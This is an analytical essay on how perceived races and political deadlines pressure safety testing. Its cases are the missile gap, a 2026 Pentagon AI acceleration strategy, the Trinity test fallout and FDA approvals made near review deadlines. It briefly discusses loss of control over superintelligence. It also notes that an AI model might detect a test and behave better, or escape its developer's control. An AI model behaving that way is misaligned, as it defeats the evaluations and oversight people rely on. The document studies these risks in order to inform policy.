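
The missile gap was in America's favour. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles and the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Counts that include launch pads at the Soviet test range give a slightly higher Soviet total. Photographs from the first American spy satellites did much to settle which side was ahead.

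The build-up continued after the correction, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Robert McNamara, who had overseen most of the expansion as defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. He also defended the original decision, saying he had to allow for the much larger force the Soviet Union could have built.

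Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a case of a state cutting corners because it wrongly thought it was behind. They chose the case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model. The case is also mostly about how many missiles to build and how fast, which is quite different from declaring a system safe too early. It does show that a country can act for years on a badly wrong estimate, and that a better estimate may not slow it down.

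### Why the estimates ran high

The most obvious cause was secrecy. A closed state hides its failures as well as its successes, so a rival that has achieved nothing can look much like one that is hiding a lot. American spy planes had not found fields of Soviet missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country. Silence can also be evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

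Institutional interest probably contributed too. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimate in 1960. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money and so had reason to keep their figure low, gave the lowest. Even their figure was more than twelve times too high. Self-interest may explain why the agencies disagreed, but it can't explain why all their estimates were too high.

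Fear of blame may explain some of the rest. An analyst who overestimates a rival wastes money, but one who underestimates it may have to explain a surprise attack. Suppose she expects nine times as much blame for each missile she falls short by as for each one she overshoots by. To minimize her expected blame, she should report a figure she thinks has a 90% chance of being too high. If her best guess is 50 missiles but she sees a one-in-ten chance of more than 200, she reports 200. She may think of this as ordinary prudence. A minister who takes the figure for a best guess and adds his own margin will then count the caution twice.

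By the time the intelligence improves, the schedule no longer depends on it. The project has hired people, signed contracts and promised dates, and its supporters have found further reasons to continue. In the formula from the previous section, a fall in *h* should reduce how much risk the signer will accept, but it does so only if somebody is responsible for revising the number. Neither Alsos nor the satellite photographs prompted such a review.

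These problems could be worse for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side may form a different view of who is ahead. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the models inside can do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that the story of a race with China suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple message. The article is a legal argument and offers no direct evidence that anyone has inflated an intelligence estimate about AI.

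A wrong estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that starts racing changes its opponent's expectations and may convince the opponent that mutual restraint is impossible. The opponent then speeds up, which gives the first state's analysts real evidence of a race.

### When the rival is real

The two cases are famous because the estimates were so wrong, so they can't show how often such fears are justified. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, the CIA had not yet learned of the test, and one of its reports still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. A project that dismissed every warning as exaggerated would also have underestimated Soviet progress. The surprise may have led analysts to estimate high in the following decade, although that is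 hard to prove.

The 1949 Soviet test does not show that more haste would have kept the United States further ahead. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the spying probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If a rival can steal the result, each month a project saves by cutting its tests may also save the rival a month.

Accurate news about a rival can also cause haste, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. President Eisenhower had not prioritised speed in the American satellite programme, partly because his officials underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he pushed the delayed Vanguard project forward, and a test that should have been routine became a public attempt to catch up. In December the rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded on the launch pad.

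## Does security urgency already weigh on AI testing?

Security urgency already weighs on AI testing in the US military, at least in written policy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy telling his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War (2026), still legally the Department of Defense, announced the strategy three days later in a press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. A defence department has no customers to lose to another company, so commercial competition cannot explain its hurry. Hegseth's stated reason is that military AI is a race against America's adversaries.

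### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to fielding AI quickly, along with contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network. He ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". In a speech at SpaceX the same month, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

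The strategy also changes what managers have to report. The department's digital and AI office must measure how quickly each of seven leading projects deploys its systems, and rank other projects by "speed and impact". Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. A system that failed often would presumably do badly on those measures eventually, but Hegseth did not ask anyone to count failures or record how much testing each system had received. A manager who spends another month on tests will look slower in the next report, and the benefit of the extra testing may never be visible.

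In his sentence about alignment, Hegseth openly accepts a risk instead of understating it. But he also told officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". In the formula from the second section, that order fixes *hR*, the expected loss from a rival getting ahead, at a wartime level, so intelligence that China had fallen behind would not lower it. And if officials waive tests, they know less about the risk they are accepting.

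### How far the strategy carries over to a single project

The department buys most of its advanced models rather than training them. The 30-day period starts at public release, so the developer has already run its own tests and decided to launch. If the department approves a model too quickly, soldiers could get an unreliable one. But a single project would also have to make the earlier decisions that the department leaves to developers.

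Hegseth doesn't define "alignment" either. AI researchers use the word for whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but he may have meant something looser, such as how well a model fits the department's procedures. The only part of the strategy about how models should behave concerns "ideological 'tuning'" and developers' limits on lawful military use.

He also prefers competition to central planning and wants small teams to compete for resources, which is nearly the opposite of a single project. Finally, the board cannot waive statutes. It could presumably waive internal policies, which include much of the department's guidance on testing AI, but there seems to be no public list of its waivers. The strategy is therefore good evidence that senior officials will openly rank speed above caution because of a foreign rival, but weak evidence about how often anyone has skipped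 a test as a result.

### What has happened under it

The department has moved more slowly than it said it would. Hegseth said in January that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would go live that month on GenAI.mil, the department's AI website. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that it arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT. An official told her that day that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The delay doesn't show that Grok had longer testing, since contracts or network approvals could explain it just as well. Both models had "Impact Level 5" approval, which covers how securely the hosting system handles sensitive data, not whether the model's answers are reliable.

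Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven leading projects and said nothing about their status. In May it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not add evaluators, facilities or lawyers to match, and it had already cut its operational test office the year before. The stakes are high because US Central Command had used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first day of its campaign against Iran.

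Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to speed were overdue for removal, but they argue that a 30-day limit defeats its own purpose. If nobody has found out how a model fails, its users learn not to trust it and work around it. This argument is useful inside a hurried organisation because a tester can make it without disputing that there is a race.

The department's dispute with Anthropic shows a different kind of pressure. Hegseth's strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The department refused, labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge called those actions "illegal and baseless". Anthropic could refuse and sue because it was a separate company with other customers, advantages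 that a safety team inside a state project would lack.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, has said that AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A customer can reasonably expect that of a supplier, but if the state built the model itself, the officials in a hurry to use it would also be responsible for its safety.

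### The president and the new task force

President Trump has taken a similar position on the industry as a whole. In late September, after several AI executives had warned about the pace of development, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. His main argument, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), is that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage.

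On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the group has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, so its findings would be due in early February 2027. It will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents. Clayton believes that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make the risks easier to deal with. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he told CNBC in September that no American should think a pause was a good strategy, because other countries would carry on.

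As intelligence director, he oversees the agencies that estimate China's progress, and as head of the task force, he has to keep the United States ahead of China. An estimate that China is close makes the second job look more important. Nobody has shown that this has affected any estimate, but the missile-gap figures are a reason for someone else to check the estimates.

The arrangement would matter more in a single project. David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor as the White House's AI chief, told the companies in September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. While companies build the models, they can choose to slow down even if a president refuses to make them. In a state-run project, the president's refusal would probably determine the schedule.

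### How close China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Taken at face value, that would let an American project spend an extra month on testing and still lead by about six months.

The figure compares only released models, so it misses anything either side hasn't released. It depends on benchmark scores, which developers can train their models to raise. It doesn't count the computing power available to run many copies of a model, or how well an army uses the models it has, which Kane and Chaudhry consider more important than fielding the most advanced system first. It also describes past gaps, and a stolen model could close the next one overnight. Most importantly, a lag in months doesn't measure how much harm would follow if the lead disappeared. That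 depends on how decisive the technology is, and the argument for hurrying assumes that it is very decisive.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two premises from those who favour a race and argue that these are reasons not to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that three dangers follow from these premises.

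- **War.** A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to stop it from retaliating. A rival that saw this coming might attack the project's data centres first. It would have no reason to do so if it didn't understand the technology, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But a rival that doesn't understand the technology isn't racing, a project this large would be hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.
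- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew too fast for other states to catch up, and such growth would also leave little time to work out how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so a race to defend democracy might end it.

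If these dangers are serious, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, even quite unreliable inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

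The result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth less than 2, the state would race whatever its rival did. A leader who thinks superintelligence is mostly safe may well value restraint that low. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added that it had "some bad elements" and needed care.

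The case for urgency is strongest when a state doubts that its rival will ever hold back. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They also give an example in which hurrying seems right. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build, so building it carries a 10% risk of disaster. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which the United States considers just as bad, so it should build.

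However, like Bostrom's 97% figure, that example leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the 20% danger from China is spread evenly over 40 months, so each month of delay adds half a percentage point of risk, and each month of testing and repairs removes a tenth of the remaining danger of losing control. The first month of waiting removes one point of risk and adds only half a point, and waiting remains worthwhile for seven months. If the danger from China all fell within the next ten months, each month of delay would add two points, and the state should launch immediately. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that even someone who accepts the case for building first needs to know how fast the rival is moving before skipping a test.

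Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and Hegseth is mostly concerned with getting existing models into use, so their argument doesn't refute his strategy. If AI improves armies gradually, there may be no single decisive moment and the three dangers are smaller. But a month's delay would also do less harm, which makes it harder to justify waiving tests.

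### Officials who want more testing

Concern about security has also led the government to ask for more testing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order giving the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Fear of an adversary makes it more urgent for officials to learn what a model could do as a weapon than whether it might misbehave in their own hands.

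Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. He wants them to have the most advanced models "without delay", but he requires rigorous testing and asks for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry read the memorandum as another order to deploy new models within a month, but the public text has no such deadline. They also complain that no office is responsible for making sure the systems are safe. That seems a little harsh, since Trump gave the secretary of war, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the intelligence director 120 days to submit standard testing methods. They complain about money too, which is fairer, because he directed no new funding to the work.

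One piece of counter-evidence is the US dialogue with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold talks by November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two governments are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

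The dialogue suggests that rival countries can still cooperate on some safety work. Better test methods would help a signer on either side, and a warning channel might stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But nothing Bessent described would require either government to hold back a model that failed its tests, or let either check whether the other had run them.

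## Did the Potsdam Conference change how safely Trinity was tested?

Outsiders can't yet tell which tests, if any, the Pentagon has skipped to field AI faster, but the first atomic bomb test is much better documented. The Manhattan Project carried out the test, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. No company was competing for the work, and Germany had surrendered in May. But President Truman was about to meet Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, outside Berlin, and wanted to know whether the bomb worked. The conference made the organisers reluctant to wait for better weather, and the test went ahead without the wind that doctors had relied on in their plan for radioactive dust.

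### Why 16 July?

The organisers first aimed for 4 July, and the date then moved several times:

| When | Test date | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 13 July at the earliest | None given |
| 30 June | 16 July | Earliest dates that division leaders could meet; time for important experiments |
| Early July | General Groves asks for 14 July, the test team for 17 July | Potsdam, for Groves |
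| 7 July | 16 July, no earlier | Parts of the bomb not ready before then |
| 12 July | 16 July "if possible" | "Other reasons" |

*The Trinity Test*, a draft history for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes the pressure as political. Groves wanted Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, to have the test result at Potsdam. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told Groves that 16 July was the earliest possible date. Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, which reproduces a history of the laboratory, attributes the date to the division leaders' estimates and doesn't mention Potsdam.

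Bainbridge (1976), the physicist who ran the test, supports parts of both explanations in *Trinity*. He wrote the report soon after the event, although the public version came three decades later. He says that moving the test from 13 to 16 July made room for important experiments, and that "commitments had been made in Washington" to fire as soon after 15 July as possible.

These explanations are compatible. The change on 30 June delayed the test by three days, so a political deadline can't have caused the change. The deadline does explain why nobody waited for better weather once the bomb was ready. Jack Hubbard, the project's meteorologist, thought 18–19 or 20–21 July would be ideal and 12–14 July second best. He listed 16 July only as a possibility.

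The medical group's log, in papers collected by the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1947), also records that by late June the doctors could no longer count on the weather they had requested, because of pressure to fire as soon as possible. The "other reasons" in the table come from the same log. Neither the log nor Bainbridge's passage on the schedule mentions Potsdam, so the link between Potsdam and this pressure depends on Groves and later histories.

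### How Truman timed the conference

Churchill had wanted to meet Stalin sooner, but Truman told him he couldn't leave Washington before the financial year ended on 30 June. On 6 June, however, Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman had put the meeting off until 15 July to give the bomb project more time. The original test date of 4 July would have left 11 days to spare, but two postponements of the test in June used them up, and the test then had to fit the conference schedule.

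Groves explained why he kept to the schedule in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025). A successful test would affect the ultimatum that the Allies were about to send Japan, and he believed that each day's delay might prolong the war by a day. He also feared that damp would cause a short circuit if the finished bomb were left on its tower in the rain, but that can't explain why he wanted a mid-July test.

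The argument about the war is more serious. If Groves was right, a day's delay would have led to many deaths, and *B* in the formula from the second section would have been very large. But the Allies didn't issue the ultimatum until 26 July, so a test on 18 July, or even 21 July, need not have delayed it. The project never planned to test the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August, so its use didn't depend on Trinity's result either. Groves couldn't have known these dates for certain. Even so, the clearest benefit of a result by 16 July was diplomatic. Stimson's diary, quoted by Isegoria, records Churchill's impression that Truman was "a changed man" in the talks after reading Groves's report on the test.

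### How the doctors lost their wind

An atomic explosion near the ground lifts dust, makes it radioactive and drops it downwind as fallout. Few people at Los Alamos worried much about this until shortly before the test. In June the scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that dust would fall on nearby towns and force the army to evacuate them. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, they estimated that a person could receive about 22 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) in the hours after the explosion. The accepted daily limit was 0.1 roentgens, and 400 to 500 received at once would kill about half of those exposed.

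James Nolan, an army doctor, took a monitoring and evacuation plan to Groves, who feared that an evacuation would attract reporters. Groves asked Nolan whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper publisher known for sensational stories. Groves approved the plan only after Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, intervened.

Nolan's plan of 20 June assumed particular weather, which the project did not get:

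| | Assumed in the plan | Reported before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | At least 30 mph towards the southeast, above a low layer of still air | Very light and variable up to 40,000 feet |
| Moisture | Too dry for a thunderstorm | Rain until 4:00, and humidity above 80% between 12,000 and 18,000 feet |
| Expected path of the cloud | Quickly past the nearby towns | Uncertain |

On 12 July, four days before the test, forecasters expected slow winds towards the northeast near the ground and towards the northwest higher up. The doctors realised that the dust might fall close to the site. According to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory log, the decision to fire on 16 July meant they had to extend their plans to the north at once, and two army intelligence men went to look for houses there. The next day, staff still hadn't placed some instruments at more distant points because they didn't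 know which way the wind would blow.

Earlier that year, Groves had decided not to warn nearby ranchers because, according to the CDC, the danger seemed modest "given the proper weather". The organisers later dropped that condition and still warned nobody. An AI project could make the same mistake if it approved a model for use on an isolated network, then connected it to the internet to meet a deadline without reviewing the approval.

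### The last night

The test was scheduled for 4:00 a.m. on 16 July. Rain and lightning moved in on Sunday evening, and Groves and Oppenheimer went outside every few minutes to look at the sky. They postponed the explosion to 5:30. The rain stopped at about 4:00, and at 4:45 Hubbard reported that the weather would hold for two hours.

Four people had to agree to go ahead: Oppenheimer, Bainbridge, Hubbard and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell. Bainbridge records that one dissenting vote was enough to call off the test. This was a strong rule, because anyone with doubts didn't have to persuade the others. Nobody dissented, and they gave final approval at 5:10. But none of the four was a doctor, and Louis Hempelmann, who led the medical group, had no vote although he was in the control shelter.

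The project also lost some measurements by keeping to the date. Two B-29 bombers were supposed to drop pressure gauges near the explosion, but the weather kept them out of position and the gauges recorded nothing. The organisers planned the test to collect this kind of data, so their willingness to lose it suggests how much they wanted to keep the date.

### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

On the evening before the test, the physicist Enrico Fermi annoyed Groves by taking bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Groves later decided that Fermi had been trying to calm people's nerves. According to the CDC, Bainbridge was furious when he heard such talk.

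In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Most of the air is nitrogen, and if a bomb made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei could fuse and release energy. The reaction would spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy, mainly as radiation. Hans Bethe and others studied the problem, and Teller and Emil Konopinski wrote up the results in December 1943. They found a safety factor of at least 60, which appears to mean that the air would lose energy at least 60 times as fast as fusion supplied it.

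Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed a fuller report in August 1946, a year after Trinity. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted very readily and still found that the fire would die out. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. They called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

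Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. A safety factor can't show whether the project met that limit, because it compares two rates of energy flow, whereas the chance of catastrophe depends on how likely the physicists were to have made a serious mistake.

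The Potsdam schedule doesn't seem to have affected the physicists' judgment about whether the test could ignite the atmosphere. They had reached their conclusion 19 months before the test and weren't waiting for new data, so they would have learned nothing from a few more days. They might have used a much longer delay to measure how readily nitrogen reacts, but nobody appears to have proposed one.

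### Where the fallout went

The explosion was equivalent to about 21,000 tons of TNT, though six days earlier the planners had thought 4,000 tons most likely. Much of the fallout drifted northeast. That morning, monitors measured 15 roentgens per hour seven miles northeast of Bingham, a small settlement near the test site, and then lost radio contact with the base. About 160 soldiers were waiting with vehicles to evacuate people and had a cover story ready about leaking gas shells. Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitoring of nearby towns, released the soldiers at about 1 p.m.

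The next day two doctors found the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson, in an adobe house about a mile from the hottest area. The army's survey had missed them. The doctors decided not to evacuate the family, and confirmed the decision two days later. Hempelmann estimated that the Ratliffs received 47 roentgens in two weeks, compared with a normal limit of 1.4 for that period.

Warren reported to Groves on 21 July that the dust had been "potentially a very dangerous hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. *Safety and the Trinity Test*, a history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, gives this wording; the National Security Archive has "very serious hazard". Warren recommended that any future test take place at least 150 miles from where anyone lived.

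The harm to health is much less certain than the contamination. In a 2010 report, CDC researchers found that radiation in some public areas had been 10,000 times the level now allowed. But the 1945 monitors had not measured what people breathed, ate or drank, so the researchers declined to estimate how many had been harmed. The National Cancer Institute later estimated, according to a National Security Archive summary, that fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people living in New Mexico in 1945, and 0.3% of all their cancers. These figures are projections from reconstructed doses, and nobody can identify which patients' cancers were caused by the fallout.

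### Would waiting two to five days have helped?

Weather that was better for the test overall may not have been safer for people living nearby. Hubbard had chosen his dates to suit photographers and pilots as well as doctors. On 22 July Warren wrote to Nolan that if they had laid the fallout down in a steady wind, as planned, "we would have had a high mortality". A steady wind can concentrate dust in a narrow strip. If the same dust had fallen on a strip half as wide, a house that received 47 roentgens might have received 94. But a fast wind would have spread the dust over a longer distance, and drier air would have reduced the chance of rain washing it down in one place. No one seems to have reconstructed what a test on 18 or 20 July would have done.

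More time would probably have improved the search for houses. The doctors found the Ratliffs within a day and a half of the explosion, so a few more days of surveying beforehand might well have found them in time. But finding them might not have been enough to reduce their exposure. On 10 July Oppenheimer had approved a rule that the army should evacuate people if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens, and the Ratliffs' estimated total was below that. A warning to stay indoors and protect their drinking water might have helped more, but secrecy ruled that out.

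A short delay might have given tired staff a rest, but it would not have changed the size of the explosion, the height of the tower or the distance to the nearest ranch. Bainbridge wrote that the two men in charge of the timing circuits had worked 18 hours a day for two weeks, "almost beyond human endurance". For future tests, he recommended a firm order at least six months ahead and no new experiments in the last six weeks.

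### Did anyone sign a false declaration?

No signed statement that the fallout would stay below a set limit seems to have survived. Warren had to give the medical plans final clearance, but those plans assumed that dust might reach people and that the army might have to move them. His clearance was closer to accepting a risk than to certifying that it was small. The people living downwind knew nothing about the risk and had no part in accepting it.

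The radiation limits are more troubling. Nolan's plan had advised that nobody should willingly take more than 5 roentgens at one time. Under the rule approved on 10 July, evacuation started at 60 roentgens. The two limits had different purposes, since evacuating a family also has drawbacks. But in the final days before the test, after the wind forecast had worsened, the doctors also raised their "upper safe limit" to 15 roentgens per hour at the peak. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory log doesn't record the previous limit or a reason for the change, so we can't conclude from it that the doctors raised the limit because of the test date. Still, a project can keep its schedule without recording a false number if it raises the limit it calls safe when the forecast worsens.

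The army lied to the public about the explosion, blaming an ammunition store, but that was a cover story, not a safety assessment. Warren's reports after the test are harder to judge. He told Groves that no house his staff had investigated received a dangerous amount of radiation. The next day he told Nolan privately that monitors had found 30 to 40 roentgens "near a lot of houses", and called it a narrow escape. Both statements could be true under the project's rules, because the evacuation limit began at 60 roentgens.

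## What do political deadlines do to safety approvals?

Trinity was a single test, and nobody can rerun it without the Potsdam deadline. Drug approvals are better for measuring a deadline's effect, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved hundreds of new drugs, some just before a deadline and others well away from one. The FDA also has no competitor, since a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States can't apply to another regulator.

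Before 1992, FDA reviewers had no time limit. That year Congress passed a law under which drug companies pay fees for reviews and the FDA aims to finish 90% of them on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs it was 12 months until 1997, when it fell to ten. No law requires the FDA to meet these limits, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that missing too many could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid for its staff.

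### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. They then looked at which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label.

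The FDA objected that the study contained mistakes and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. In July Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed "a whole bunch." He also released his data and a 151-page memo. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives his results after he extended the data to 2007. The odds ratios below, calculated from the rounded percentages, compare the odds of trouble (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) in the two groups.

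| Version | Near the deadline | Other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| July 2008, corrected | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |
| July 2008, extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.3 |

Each correction narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. In the corrected version, the percentages correspond to about 13 of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and about 11 of the 226 others. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings make a large difference to the comparison.

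The effect on timing is much clearer. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review in a given month. For priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it. In the formula from the second section, the fees are part of *K*, the signer's own gain from meeting a date. Once the date has passed, that gain is lost and the reviewer has less reason to hurry.

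In their 2012 study of 337 drugs, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high for those approved near the deadline, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high. These estimates adjust for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings, so the true effects could be very large or fairly small.

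The effect could also be zero, according to Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli in *Time Enough for Safety*. Two of the three had signed the FDA's letter in 2008. They argue that the 2012 data contain clear errors and that the analysis leaves out obvious alternative explanations. In their own analysis, the effect is neither robust nor statistically significant.

Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still waiting when the deadline arrives, and they might have caused problems whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs, and in one check they used drugs from before 1992 that had spent a comparable time in review. They got much the same result but acknowledge that no study of this kind can rule out hidden differences. The deadlines almost certainly affected the timing of FDA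 approvals. They probably also made some approvals worse, but the evidence for that is weaker and comes mostly from one group of researchers.

If the harm is real, it may come from the last few weeks of a review, when the FDA settles a drug's label and consults outside experts. In 2003 government inspectors reported that staff had to rush labels to meet the deadline. Drugs reviewed under a deadline were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. In a government survey from the same period, 18% of the FDA's medical reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about it.

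### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Officials can also hurry to meet dates that carry no penalty. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approve more drugs in December than in any other month. In the United States, December accounts for 15% of approvals, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rise at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in East Asia. None of the regulators studied has a calendar-year target. The researchers think officials simply like to finish pending work before these dates.

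Drugs approved in these bursts had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was stronger in Decembers that followed a slow year. Drugs approved in December weren't chemically more novel, and American companies didn't time their applications to produce a December decision. But side-effect reports are a rough measure of safety, because drugs that more people take attract more reports. Cohen and colleagues estimate that hasty reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure the lives saved when patients got a good drug earlier.

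These results suggest that political control does not cause all of the haste. A single AI project could still approve too many models in December even if it removed every deadline set by a minister.

### From drugs to AI models

The FDA judges drugs that other organisations make. A single project that approved its own models would have a greater stake in the outcome, so the people signing the approvals would probably face more pressure. The FDA also starts with results from human trials, and a drug can't notice that it is in a trial and behave better, as an AI model might. Doctors can stop prescribing a bad drug, and the harm usually appears patient by patient. If a model escaped its developer's control, it might be impossible to correct a mistaken approval.

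Sample size is another problem, because the estimate above is uncertain even with more than 300 approvals. A single project might approve only a few major models a year, so nobody could show statistically that its deadlines were making it careless. Investigators would have to examine how it reached each decision, as historians have done with state programmes that faced political deadlines.

### American missile defence, 2002–2004

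On 17 December 2002, President Bush ordered the military to field a first defence against long-range missiles in 2004. The system was meant to destroy a warhead in space by hitting it with a "kill vehicle" launched on a rocket. Six days before the order, a test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Including that failure, the system had hit its target in five of eight attempts since 1999, all using a slower stand-in for the rocket the military planned to use.

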